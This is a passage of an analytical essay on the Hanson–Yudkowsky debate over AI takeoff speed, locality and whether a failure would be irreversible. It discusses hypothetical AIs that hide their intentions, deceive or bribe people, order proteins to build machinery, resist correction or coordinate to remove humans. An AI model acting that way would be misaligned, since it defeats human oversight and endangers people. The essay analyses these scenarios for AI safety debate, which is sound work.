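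He also asked whether an AI's creators could discover its goals by slowing its growth as it approached human level. Yudkowsky's post of 3 December contains a partial answer. One of the three paths he considered possible was a Friendly AI that its builders understood deeply, and that would put off some improvements because nobody had yet verified its goals well enough. So Yudkowsky thought that builders could slow a takeoff if they understood their AI, and that the danger came from builders who lacked that understanding.

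### Plutonium and reaction time

Yudkowsky illustrated the lack of time with a sphere of plutonium that an accident has made prompt critical, so that the reaction no longer depends on delayed neutrons. Even at k = 1.0006, the value in Fermi's reactor, its output can double in a tenth of a second. That value looks harmless, because each generation of neutrons is only 0.06% larger than the last. After n generations the output has grown by a factor of k^n, so the number of generations it takes to double is

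n = ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,156

If 1,156 generations fit into a tenth of a second, each one lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second. In Fermi's reactor, the delayed neutrons stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second. (Yudkowsky's figure really fits a graphite reactor like Fermi's. In solid plutonium a generation lasts around ten billionths of a second, so the output would double in about a hundred-thousandth of a second. This only strengthens his point.)

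Only a small change in k separates the two situations. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi would have reached prompt criticality if he had raised k by about another 0.65%. He knew this in advance, went no further, and shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, when its output had doubled 14 times, growing about 16,000-fold. In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) applies the same physics to present-day AI. He argues that self-improving AI stays governable only while certain delays keep it slow enough for human institutions to act, and that these delays are eroding.

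Yudkowsky had told the Chicago story at more length in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post of 24 November. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky wrote that if Fermi had assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56, students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger. A small, smooth change in the pile produced a completely different kind of behaviour, and nobody could have predicted where that would happen without a theory.

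But Fermi could also learn a lot while the pile was still below the threshold. On the final day his team drew out the last control rod in steps. After the first step he pointed to the place on the graph where the radiation would level off, and a few minutes later it levelled off there. He had a theory that covered the pile on both sides of the threshold, so he could use measurements from below it to predict what would happen above it. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had no such theory. He also expected a self-improving AI to grow less predictably than a uranium pile, because it can't apply the same improvement twice and has to keep inventing new ones.

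Yudkowsky thought the nearest thing to such an experiment in AI was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. Eurisko used rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules it used for rewriting rules. It became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to further improvements, even though Lenat helped prune the rules. Eurisko was harmless because it stalled, but that also meant people could not learn from it what an AI that kept improving would do.

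The comparison with a chain reaction works well for speed but less well for the rest of the argument. On the morning of Fermi's experiment, a radiation detector triggered an emergency rod, which shut the pile down without anyone having to react. An automatic safeguard like this can act as fast as the process it guards against, as long as the process doesn't try to disable it. An AI with the wrong goals might try, which a chain reaction can't do, and that is a better reason than speed for thinking that nobody could stop a strong AI.

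Plutonium accidents killed two physicists at Los Alamos, Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946. Slotin had no time to correct his mistake, but his colleagues were able to stop experimenting by hand and work by remote control. The no-retries claim holds only if one mistake ends everyone's chance of correction, and a fast reaction does not do that by itself.

### The two-year takeoff

On 11 December Yudkowsky relaxed the speed requirement in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions without the arguments for them. He wrote that a foom would probably be fast by human standards if it happened at all, but that his core argument did not require it to take only a week. A foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument".

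He measured these periods in serial operations, the steps a processor takes one after another. A 2 GHz processor takes two billion steps a second, or roughly 10^15 in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky called this range a narrow window, since a week and a century differ by only four orders of magnitude. People find the difference enormous because they live and think on that scale, but he saw nothing special about it for a computer.

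By Yudkowsky's figures, neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so a chain of them would need some 40 million years to take as many steps as the processor takes in two years. A single processor step accomplishes far less than a thought, so this doesn't mean the AI would do 40 million years' worth of thinking. Yudkowsky was measuring how much the AI could do during the takeoff, not how much people could do in the same time. Two years is a long time for people. In 1954, the Comet investigators took less than six months to get from the year's first crash to a split fuselage in the test tank.

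Hanson replied that if a foom took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. The exchange in the e-book ends with Yudkowsky's answer that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

Suppose outsiders notice the AI at time v, and it becomes too strong to stop at time s. They have s − v in which to act. If the whole takeoff lasts a week, s − v is at most a week, however closely everyone is watching, so speed alone rules out a correction. If the takeoff lasts two years, s − v could be nearly two years. It falls to zero only if nobody outside the project finds out until the AI is already too strong, so in this case the argument against a correction depends on secrecy rather than speed.

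Secrecy gives the argument weaker support. Yudkowsky's best precedent is probably the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were working on, and the American public did not learn of it for about three years. But Soviet agents were sending reports from inside Los Alamos for much of that time. One well-informed government might be enough to give the world Hanson's year of warning, even without a public announcement.

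Readers argued about secrecy in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*. One asked what the project would do if an insider threatened to go public unless the team changed the AI's goals. Others pointed out that Apple usually kept its secrets and that Google and the larger hedge funds had kept their source code private, though one added that Google otherwise leaked "like a sieve".

Some readers doubted that exposure would make much difference. One thought most people would dismiss a programmer who said some guys in a basement were building a superintelligent machine. Another suggested that if the AI was doing anything visible, at least some people would probably want it to continue. Both objections are reasons to think people might have a year's warning and not use it, and they would apply just as well to an AI that everybody knew about.

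Yudkowsky also expected the AI to actively conceal what it was doing. On 2 December Hanson had argued that an AI would find it hard to build the equipment for a takeover undetected if manufacturing still depended on suppliers in many places. Yudkowsky replied that even a "halfway transhuman" AI with good social skills could cover its activities with excuses or bribes. He thought it could order proteins from a commercial laboratory without raising suspicion and use them to start building molecular machinery. Hanson doubted that a handful of proteins ordered by post would be enough for a takeover. Either way, an AI must already be very capable to deceive people like this, so its deception might explain how it stayed hidden towards the end of a takeoff, but not why nobody noticed it in the first year.

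Even perfect security would hide the AI only from outsiders. Its builders, who would know the most about it, could test it, repair it or switch it off throughout the two years. The two-year version is therefore incomplete without a further reason why they would fail to correct the AI in time.

### What the builders could not see

Yudkowsky's posts suggest two reasons why builders might misjudge an AI they had watched for years. One is that the AI's goals might change as it improves itself, so earlier tests would have examined goals it no longer had. In what he called the default case, researchers with only shallow insight build an AI that modifies itself haphazardly. Most of the changes make it more capable overall, but some may also alter its goals. Eventually it becomes smart enough to improve itself without changing its goals by accident, and from then on they never change.

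He wanted a guarantee that a Friendly AI's goals would survive a billion modifications in a row. Ordinary testing would not give him one. If each modification had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they would survive all billion would be about e^(−1000), which is effectively zero. Even if the risk were only one in a billion each time, the chance would be about 37%, and nobody could measure a risk that small by trial and error.

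This kind of drift requires an AI that rewrites itself many times, but the rewriting doesn't have to be fast. The billion modifications could take decades. A slower pace would still help, because the builders could periodically check the goals and go back to an earlier version if something had shifted, which they could not do if the modifications all happened over a weekend.

The other reason does not depend on self-improvement. Yudkowsky took his example from a book that proposed to make an AI value happiness by training it on pictures of smiling people. He predicted that such an AI would transform the galaxy into tiny molecular smiley faces. While the AI is weak, it can only get more smiles by doing things that people like, so it behaves as its makers hoped. Once it is strong enough to manufacture smiles directly, it does that instead. Its goal is the same throughout, so the makers could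 have tested the weak version in the same way for another ten years without discovering the problem.

If a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak, and nobody can stop it once it is strong, there is no second try, even if the takeoff lasts thirty years and happens in full public view. People would see the AI behave well, give it more and more to do, and discover the mistake only when they could no longer correct it. This argument doesn't depend on a runaway or a secret project.

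Without a fast takeoff, however, the argument needs a much stronger claim about testing than Yudkowsky's claim on 11 December that tests could not guarantee an AI's values. Tests cannot guarantee that an aircraft is safe either, yet aircraft have become safe. In a takeoff lasting a week, the modest claim is sufficient, because the builders can run few tests and have no time to act on a bad result. Over many years, they could compare versions of the AI at many levels of ability, study how it works inside and watch how its goals carry over to new situations. Ruling out a second try would then require that all of this evidence still mislead them or reach them too late. Hanson came closer to this stronger claim when he summarized Yudkowsky as saying that without a careful proof "you have no idea what it wants". Researchers can now partly check the stronger claim against real systems, which they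 could not do in 2008.

### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky had given a longer account of the danger before the debate began, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a chapter written for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He begins the chapter by warning that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Few people would press a button if they knew it would cause a global catastrophe, but people might press it if they were sure it did something else. In the same way, he argued, researchers might combine algorithms that worked, without understanding how the combination worked, and still feel confident that the result would be friendly. Not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, he added, provided that people know they don't know.

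He compared civil engineers with alchemists. Engineers design a particular bridge that they understand well enough to say it will carry a 30-ton vehicle, and they leave a safety margin. They don't need to predict whether an arbitrary structure would carry the same load. Alchemists expected a series of reagents to turn lead into gold, but couldn't explain why it shouldn't turn gold into lead. He thought that some AI researchers had expected intelligence from their programs in much the same way, and he feared that others would do the same with friendliness.

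None of this depends on how fast AI improves. People can hold a mistaken belief for decades, although a slow takeoff would give them more chances to notice that something was wrong.

Yudkowsky also described the runaway in the chapter, where he told the story of Fermi's pile and concluded that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching some threshold. He said he assumed large jumps partly because he thought them likely and partly because he considered this the cautious assumption.

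His discussion of the AI trained on smiles matters most for the no-retries claim. He divided the AI's development into an early stage, when its programmers are smarter than it is and can change its code without its consent, and a later stage, when they can't. He expected the AI to seem fine in the early stage and to fail disastrously in the later one. If people then tried to correct it, it might resist, and if it was smarter than they were, it would probably win. Earlier in the chapter, he had explained why he rated intelligence so highly as a source of power. Humans defeated lions and wolves by inventing weapons that nothing in the animals' world had prepared them for, rather than by growing better claws.

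This is the no-retries claim without a fast takeoff. The argument requires only that the AI's behaviour is misleading at first and that the AI later becomes too strong to stop. The two stages are defined by the AI's ability relative to its programmers, however long it takes to move from one to the other. Yudkowsky could have given this answer when Hanson pointed out that a two-year takeoff might leave a year for correction. Instead he appealed to a local and secret takeoff, so his reply depended on the assumption that one project could get far ahead of everyone else without their finding out.

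## Whether growth would be concentrated in one project

Yudkowsky's defence of the two-year takeoff relied on one project getting far ahead of everyone else. At the end of November 2008, Hanson found the speed of a foom hardest to believe, but a week later he wrote in a post called *Wrapping Up* that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". By then he could imagine AI as a whole growing very fast, but he could not see why the growth would stay within one project.

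### Architecture and content

Hanson divided complex systems into architecture and content. Architecture is the few most important and least modular features, which everything else depends on. Content is the many small, modular features that people can add or replace one at a time. For Hanson, a mind's content includes facts, skills, and anything that helps it notice useful patterns.

If AI improves mainly through better architecture, a team that makes a deep discovery can keep it secret and jump ahead. If AI instead improves mainly by gaining content, each step is small and rivals can copy or buy it. Hanson expected developers to share most of their content. In that case, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but no single project would be likely to leave the others far behind.

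In *Friendliness Factors*, a post of 16 November, Hanson had listed fifteen things that affect how far the winner of a technological race finishes ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger if the competitors start with unequal resources, if one win makes the next easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller if firms need each other's products, share standards, or learn about each other's work through leaks. He thought leaks explained much of history. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every other, but latecomers to farming and industry still gained a great deal because information was much easier to copy by then.

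Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added factors of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output helps it make its next improvement. But he and Hanson disagreed about which factors would be strongest in AI. Hanson later said he expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide unless information turned out to be about as hard to share as it had been between humans and chimpanzees.

### Trading improvements

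Yudkowsky thought that AIs of different designs would find it very hard to share what they had learned. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept, so they would in effect think in different languages. Even two copies of the same program would need a special language to exchange what they had learned. In 2008, researchers had each new AI program learn from the beginning from a set of examples, rather than buying ready-made knowledge to plug into it, and cheaper computing would make this easier.

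Yudkowsky expected the same barrier to stop AIs from trading improvements to their code. An AI can change its own program much more easily than it can adapt that change for an AI with a completely different program. A few general algorithms might spread, but any AI that could understand them and fit them into its own design would already be able to do AI theory. He thought a takeoff would have started before there were many such AIs. Each AI would therefore keep its improvements, along with whatever they later made possible.

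Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge, as cars did after the early steam-powered models. He argued that academic researchers built incompatible systems because they wanted to publish papers, and that commercial developers would try much harder to match standards. He also thought an AI would need far too much content for a team to start from nothing, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture.

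Yudkowsky based his argument on the AI research of his day and said it would hold unless conditions changed drastically, which made the argument unusually easy to check later.

### How developers would correct a failure

Hanson thought that AI developers, like people who raise pit bulls, should have to show that they could pay for plausible harm, perhaps by buying insurance. Insurers would test the AI for ways it could hurt people, and would want development to slow down if the results were worrying. Developers who feared losing the race could buy shares in each other or agree to share information.

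He saw one weakness in these incentives. A developer might keep most of the profit from a cooperative AI but bear only part of the losses from a destructive one, which could justify wider regulation.

If an AI in this world stole money or injured people, its developer would have to pay, insurers would refuse to cover similar systems, and customers would move to competitors. Police, courts and rival firms would have AIs of their own, and together they would be much stronger than the failed system. Engineers could then find the fault and fix it, as they did with the Comet.

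*Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) contains Hanson's fullest statement of this view. Firms and nations are already more powerful than any individual, and in his view smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control, without outsiders having to approve their actions or understand their motives. Hanson accepted that these restraints might fail against an AI that suddenly became more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He therefore thought an AI failure could be final only if the takeoff was local, because otherwise a dangerous AI would be like one organisation among many.

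In *Foom Liability* (2023) he turned the insurance idea into a formula. An AI's owner would pay damages of

D = (M + H) · F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier above 1. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The eight are self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of tasks, deliberate deception, careless monitoring by the owner, a large change in values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing other people's property. If M is $1 million and F is 2, an AI that does $10 million of harm costs its owner $44 million with two of the signs and about $2.8 billion with all eight.

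The formula is meant to make near misses extremely expensive. Hanson reasoned that for every AI that could take over the world, there would probably be many that tried to deceive or resist their owners and failed. He thought owners who worked to prevent such attempts would also make a takeover less likely. Yudkowsky commented that he could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

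Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe large enough to destroy the courts, and smaller catastrophes can also leave victims without full compensation. In AXRP's episode *28* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil pointed out that a company whose AI killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm, and that no plausible insurance would cover the rest. Like Hanson, he proposed punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, supported some liability for developers but said it would not remove the incentive to race towards superintelligence.

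Hanson's scheme therefore depends on small failures coming first, and on other systems being sound when one fails. The sharing of content he expected keeps any one AI from getting far ahead, but it also makes the AIs more likely to fail together. Suppose ten firms each have an AI with a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw that their tests would miss. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten AIs have one is one in ten billion. If the firms have built on the same design and training data, it could be close to 10%.

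Hanson also described Yudkowsky as fearing that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all vastly underestimate the danger of new AIs. They could make that mistake even with many competing projects, and an insurer that made it would not ask for the right tests.

### AIs together against humans

Yudkowsky thought that people would be unsafe even if he was wrong about locality. In his post of 3 December, he imagined a community of AIs that freely bought and sold improvements, and wrote that "the humans are not out of the woods", because biological brains could not use those improvements. He compared humans to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology.

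Economists might answer with David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is worse at producing everything. Yudkowsky replied that the law leaves out the time and effort of dealing with the weaker party. An AI that thought thousands of times faster than a person would do better to do the work itself than to explain it at length, wait a very long time by its own standards, and then check an answer that was probably wrong.

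In reply to Hanson's post of 7 December, Yudkowsky argued that unless the AIs valued people for their own sake, they would gain a great deal by removing "statue-slow, defenseless" humans from the system, and would find it trivially easy to agree among themselves to do so.

Hanson answered that coordination depends on institutions. AIs would need property rights and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, so they would not want to threaten the rules that also protected humans. He thought it would be "far from easy" for them to exterminate humans while keeping those rules intact, and he asked why AIs that nobody had designed to be friendly should turn out completely selfish. Two days later Yudkowsky added that AIs could watch all their investments at once and read the source code of their advisers. He feared a takeoff shared among many AIs because they would cooperate so well.

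Hanson's answer gives AIs a real reason for restraint, because slower AIs might fear being next if the slowest members of society lost everything. But a society can respect property within one group while taking it from another. In the nineteenth-century United States, courts enforced contracts and land titles among settlers while the government took land from Native Americans, often in breach of its own treaties. AIs could also easily reassure every AI by taking property only from biological humans.

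Hanson expected the protection to be limited. In *Two Visions Of Heritage*, a post of 9 December, he wrote that future societies would probably enforce modest rights, such as rights to land or sunlight. These would give unproductive "ancients" a tiny share of an enormous income, which he thought would be plenty to live on. He doubted that those societies would enforce rules that gave most of the income to a few ancients. Yet humans would own almost everything when the transition began, so AIs would have the most to gain from breaking the rules then. Yudkowsky asked him to explain how a poor majority of AIs would replace such a legal system, and Hanson said he would consider writing about it.

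Yudkowsky gave the fallback more support after the Jane Street debate in 2011. He noted that the advantages of silicon and self-modifying code would not put one AI team ahead of another, because every team would have them, but humans would not. He also said humans prevailed over chimpanzees because chimpanzees could neither copy human culture nor contribute enough to benefit from it. On his account, biological humans would be in a similar position in an AI economy, except that they would start out owning it.

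By the end of 2008, Yudkowsky had an argument for a permanent loss of control that did not require one AI to outrun the others. It did require AIs to become much faster and more capable than people, a process he still called a foom. He described the outcome more fully than the path to it. In a world of many AIs, some would probably fail while each was still a small part of the economy, and people could learn from those failures. To rule out a second try, Yudkowsky needed to explain why people would see such failures too late or learn the wrong lessons from them. His example of the AI trained on smiles partly explains this, because AIs that all behave well until they are strong would produce few early failures. But he did not connect the two arguments in his exchange with Hanson, and writers such as Joe Carlsmith analysed takeovers by several AIs in detail only much later.

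### Whether alignment work can wait

Hanson's view of locality also shaped his advice. He argued that if there will be many chances to correct AI, people can save most of their effort until they know what needs correcting.

In *Foom Debate, Again*, a 2013 post included in his e-book with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that because past jumps in growth were rare, an AI's ability to change its own design was unlikely to cause a foom. He saw that ability as just one more new factor, and he called the historical evidence useful but weak. In 2017 he concluded that, apart from foom, the main reason for society as a whole to worry about AI so early was a wish for the present generation to control all future ones. He noted that every generation slowly loses control of the world to the next, and he was not sure this was a problem worth solving. In June 2022, in a post quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not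 wait on AI risk*, he compared such fears with old worries about admitting too many immigrants or letting the young question tradition.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about values as well as forecasts. Hanson expected humans to lose control of the future permanently, even without a foom, but he did not regard that as a failure. Yudkowsky thought a future in which almost nobody shared human values would be nearly worthless. If he is right, a slow and lawful handover to AIs with the wrong goals could be as final as a sudden one.

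Hanson's 2017 argument also left out the possibility that property rights collapse. He did include it in a Twitter poll that he added to the post, as one of three reasons to make AI risk a priority now, alongside foom and bad values in the default future. A collapse of property rights is close to Yudkowsky's fallback, and it requires neither a local takeoff nor a wish to control future generations.

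*Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of a September 2019 interview, records Hanson's view that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to his 2017 post, suggests that signs justifying work on AI risk may already have appeared. It also mentions that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considered alignment urgent even though he did not think foom very likely.

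Hanson restated his position in *AI Risk Again* (2023), after ChatGPT's success. He expected a transition lasting roughly a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. He compared the cost of imperfect control to the extra pay and privileges that managers take at owners' expense. That cost might be two or four times as high with AIs running firms, which he considered tolerable. He expected that a firm would occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but that humans as a whole would do well as long as each firm was a small part of the world.

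Hanson argued that people in 1500 could have done little to control the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century, and preferred to "work harder on controls" once serious problems were visible. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that people today know far too little about controlling AI but disputes that their situation resembles the one in 1500. Nobody in 1500 could experiment on a tank, but researchers can now experiment on the immediate predecessors of the AIs they worry about, so the comparison has certainly become weaker.

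Hanson allowed that testing might fail in a foom because the AI improved too quickly or because it had hidden its intentions from its owners beforehand. A decade-long transition would avoid the first problem, but an AI could still hide its intentions for ten years. In 2023 he reassured readers that chatbots were very unlike the feared systems, which would be self-improving, broadly capable agents with hidden intentions. Three years later AI was writing most of Anthropic's code and running some of its experiments, so hidden intentions accounted for much more of the remaining difference between existing AI and the feared systems.

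### The gaps between developers by 2026

Hanson has been closer to the truth about sharing. Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design, in 2017, and most leading language models still use some version of it. Developers train on much of the same public text. As Yudkowsky predicted, they cannot usefully copy one model's internal connections into another of a different design, but they can transfer much of what one model has learned by training another on text the first has written. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to improve models that Alibaba and Meta had built.

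The evidence on architecture and content is more mixed. A fairly simple architecture learned an enormous amount from largely unprocessed data, which Hanson had called a fantasy. But the data was mostly human writing, and he had told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". He did not foresee that a single company could acquire so much of it at once, without a community of AI developers to assemble it piece by piece.

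The leading AI developers have stayed fairly close together. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which did about as well on many mathematics and programming tests. R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download and run it. In 2026 several companies in the United States and China had strong models, and no small, unknown team had overtaken them all. The best open-weight models were still only months behind the leaders.

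But only a few companies can afford the chips for the largest models, so the industry is more concentrated than the one Hanson described. It has also become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* had predicted something like this, arguing that a large, well-funded organisation could stay ahead by keeping secrets even if a team in a basement could not. Another commenter thought a four-year lead, like the one the United States had over the Soviet Union in testing an atomic bomb, would be very long in a race to human-level AI.

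Outsiders can also misjudge a lead, because they compare only the models that companies have released. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before the public could use it. If the leader holds its best model back for seven months, and a rival that releases its models immediately appears to be four months behind, the true gap is eleven months. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 131 days. At that rate, a four-month lead means the leader's AI can complete tasks about twice as long as the rival's can, and an eleven-month lead means almost six times as long. Regulators and insurers who saw only released models would also be testing systems that the developer had already surpassed.

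The same delay matters more as growth speeds up. If a follower is six months behind the leader, the leader's output is 2^(6/T) times the follower's, where T is the doubling time in months. When output doubles every fifteen years, as the world economy does now, the leader is about 2% ahead. If output doubled every month, as Hanson thought it might after the transition, the leader would produce 64 times as much as the follower. Rivals could stay as close as he expected only if they also copied each other much faster, so a few months of secrecy would be enough to turn a shared takeoff into a local one.

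## Speed, jumps, concentration and irreversibility as separate assumptions

A few months' lead matters more when growth is faster, so speed can produce concentration. But a fast takeoff can be widely shared, and one project can stay ahead for years even when progress is slow. In 2008 Yudkowsky combined these properties in a single scenario. After Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought that scenario to a wider audience, other writers began to ask which parts of it the danger depended on.

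### Four properties of a takeoff

Speed is how much calendar time a change takes. Recent AI progress has been fast, but it has followed a fairly steady trend, several companies have stayed close in capability, and developers have been able to withdraw or retrain models that misbehaved.

Discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can.) Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are a good example. Between 1911 and 1986, physicists raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts from 4 to 23 degrees above absolute zero. Within about a year, new ceramics took the record to 93 degrees, which would have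 taken more than 250 years at the old rate. Laboratories around the world soon made the ceramics themselves, but the practical effects came slowly. Most hospital MRI scanners still use the older materials.

Concentration means that one project is far ahead of the rest. In an online chat about takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky pointed out that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced computer chips, had an advantage its competitors did not share, although they were investing billions and chips improve through many small steps. Intel held the lead before TSMC, so a leader can be overtaken.

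Irreversibility means that nobody can undo a failure. The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, died out after hunters from several countries had killed it for centuries. No single hunter was in charge, and some authorities had restricted the killing decades before hunters killed the last known breeding pair in 1844.

The no-retries claim is only that a failure would be irreversible. Speed, a jump and concentration are reasons for believing it, and someone who rejects one of them may still have others.

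AI Impacts found that jumps worth more than about ten years of past progress are rare in technology, at least on measures that people care about. It found the arguments it considered for AGI being an exception uncompelling, though not decisively so. It also suggested that one party would probably need a large jump to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position from which it would succeed if it tried to take over. That is doubtful if growth is fast, because a lead of a few months can then be enormous even if both projects follow the same smooth curve.

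### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano's February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* proposed what became the usual definition of a slow takeoff. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this definition in 2021, Christiano put current growth at 3–4%, which doubles output in roughly twenty years. Even his "slow" takeoff would be much faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

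Christiano's main argument was that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and that a worse version of a very powerful AI would still be extremely useful. He reasoned that if somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have spent half as much on an AI that could only transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. But according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still thought there was about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

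The word "slow" has caused a lot of confusion. Christiano meant that weaker AI would already have changed the world by the time very powerful AI arrived, so the effects would start sooner. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will keep reading the term as a prediction that powerful AI is far away, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

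*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the problem with some arithmetic. Suppose that AI can replace human workers perfectly, that AI output triples every year, and that human output stays the same. Four years before AI produces as much as all humans together, it adds only about 1% to world output. Total output then grows by about 2% in the first year, 7% in the second, 20% in the third and 50% in the fourth, and it doubles in the fifth. With a little ordinary growth in human output, total output also doubles over the first four years, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet only three years separate a year of ordinary growth from a year in which the economy doubles.

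*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Tom Davidson similarly expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The essay compares this to the surface of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely.

Yudkowsky objected to the test for a different reason. He thought regulation and institutional inertia would keep most advances out of the economic statistics, so world output might grow by about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. An AI that could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference if approval still took years, but an AI would not need approval to take over the world. The economy could therefore fail Christiano's test even if AI had improved without a jump. It could also pass the test without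 people being any safer, because world output does not measure whether they could still stop an AI.

### Whether the classic arguments need a jump

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the older arguments in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He thought many of them assumed something like Yudkowsky's brain in a box. He found it more plausible that AI would improve gradually and unevenly, perhaps through many specialised systems, and would change the world considerably along the way.

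He argued that smoother progress would also make safety problems easier to handle. If advanced AIs tend to deceive people, somewhat weaker ones would probably try it too, and do it badly. Developers would then have examples to study and strong commercial reasons to fix the problem before relying on such systems.

Garfinkel also questioned the idea that developers would first make an AI highly capable and then have to give it the right goals. In practice they do both together. If a cleaning robot threw away the furniture, its makers would consider it bad at cleaning and keep working on it. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of a powerful optimiser with more or less random goals. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's example of an AI trained on smiles, because that AI does its job well until it becomes strong enough to do something else. Garfinkel still wanted more research on AI risk, but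 he objected to how much confidence people placed in a few old arguments.

Some readers answered that he was taking the old arguments too literally. Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion implies that an AI better than humans at everything, including AI research, would improve very quickly. It does not imply that progress would be slow before then, because AI could take over AI research gradually, and progress could speed up as it did.

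In 2021, Christiano gave an example of fast progress without a jump. AI might double the speed of AI research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. Progress is fast because each doubling comes sooner than the last, though in reality something would stop this process.

A jump from self-improvement requires the further premise that self-improvement achieves almost nothing below some threshold and a great deal above it. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a threshold was still the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make a large difference to those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, want their systems to be useful and would look for such changes early.

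*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap, but only because it had neglected something obvious. Christiano's reply considerably weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, but it does not show that companies will notice every useful change early. Yudkowsky thought the history of technology was full of cases where most of the money had gone elsewhere; little of the world's spending on transport went to the Wright brothers, for example.

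### The 2021 exchanges

In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky discussed these issues at length with Christiano and with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind, and MIRI published the transcripts. Ngo and Christiano both pressed him on what would happen before the takeoff.

In their conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had relied too much on one powerful idea, self-improvement, and had paid too little attention to what might come first. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying he had overlooked a more boring way for AI to become powerful: using enormous amounts of computing power. He still thought the argument about self-improvement was correct, but said that other things were also true and had happened first.

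He added that he had always seen self-improvement as a way for an already advanced AI to go much further, not as the way AI would reach human-level generality. This does not fit well with his list of 3 December 2008, where the path he feared most began with an AI less intelligent than its programmers.

By 2021 he no longer needed a foom to explain how an AI became dangerous. He said that if people lost control of a sufficiently smart AI, it would foom afterwards, and he compared this to the total loss that follows a full nuclear exchange. In his 2008 account, the foom came first and caused people to lose control. In the later account, an AI could improve slowly and in full view for years, and the foom would only make the eventual mistake permanent.

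Christiano doubted that any single prototype could come as such a surprise. If one system could take off in a day, he argued, a system that could take off in a month would have existed years earlier and taken off instead. He also argued that AI would overtake human researchers at about the time it worked as fast as they did, so the first doublings in its usefulness would take around a year, not a few weeks.

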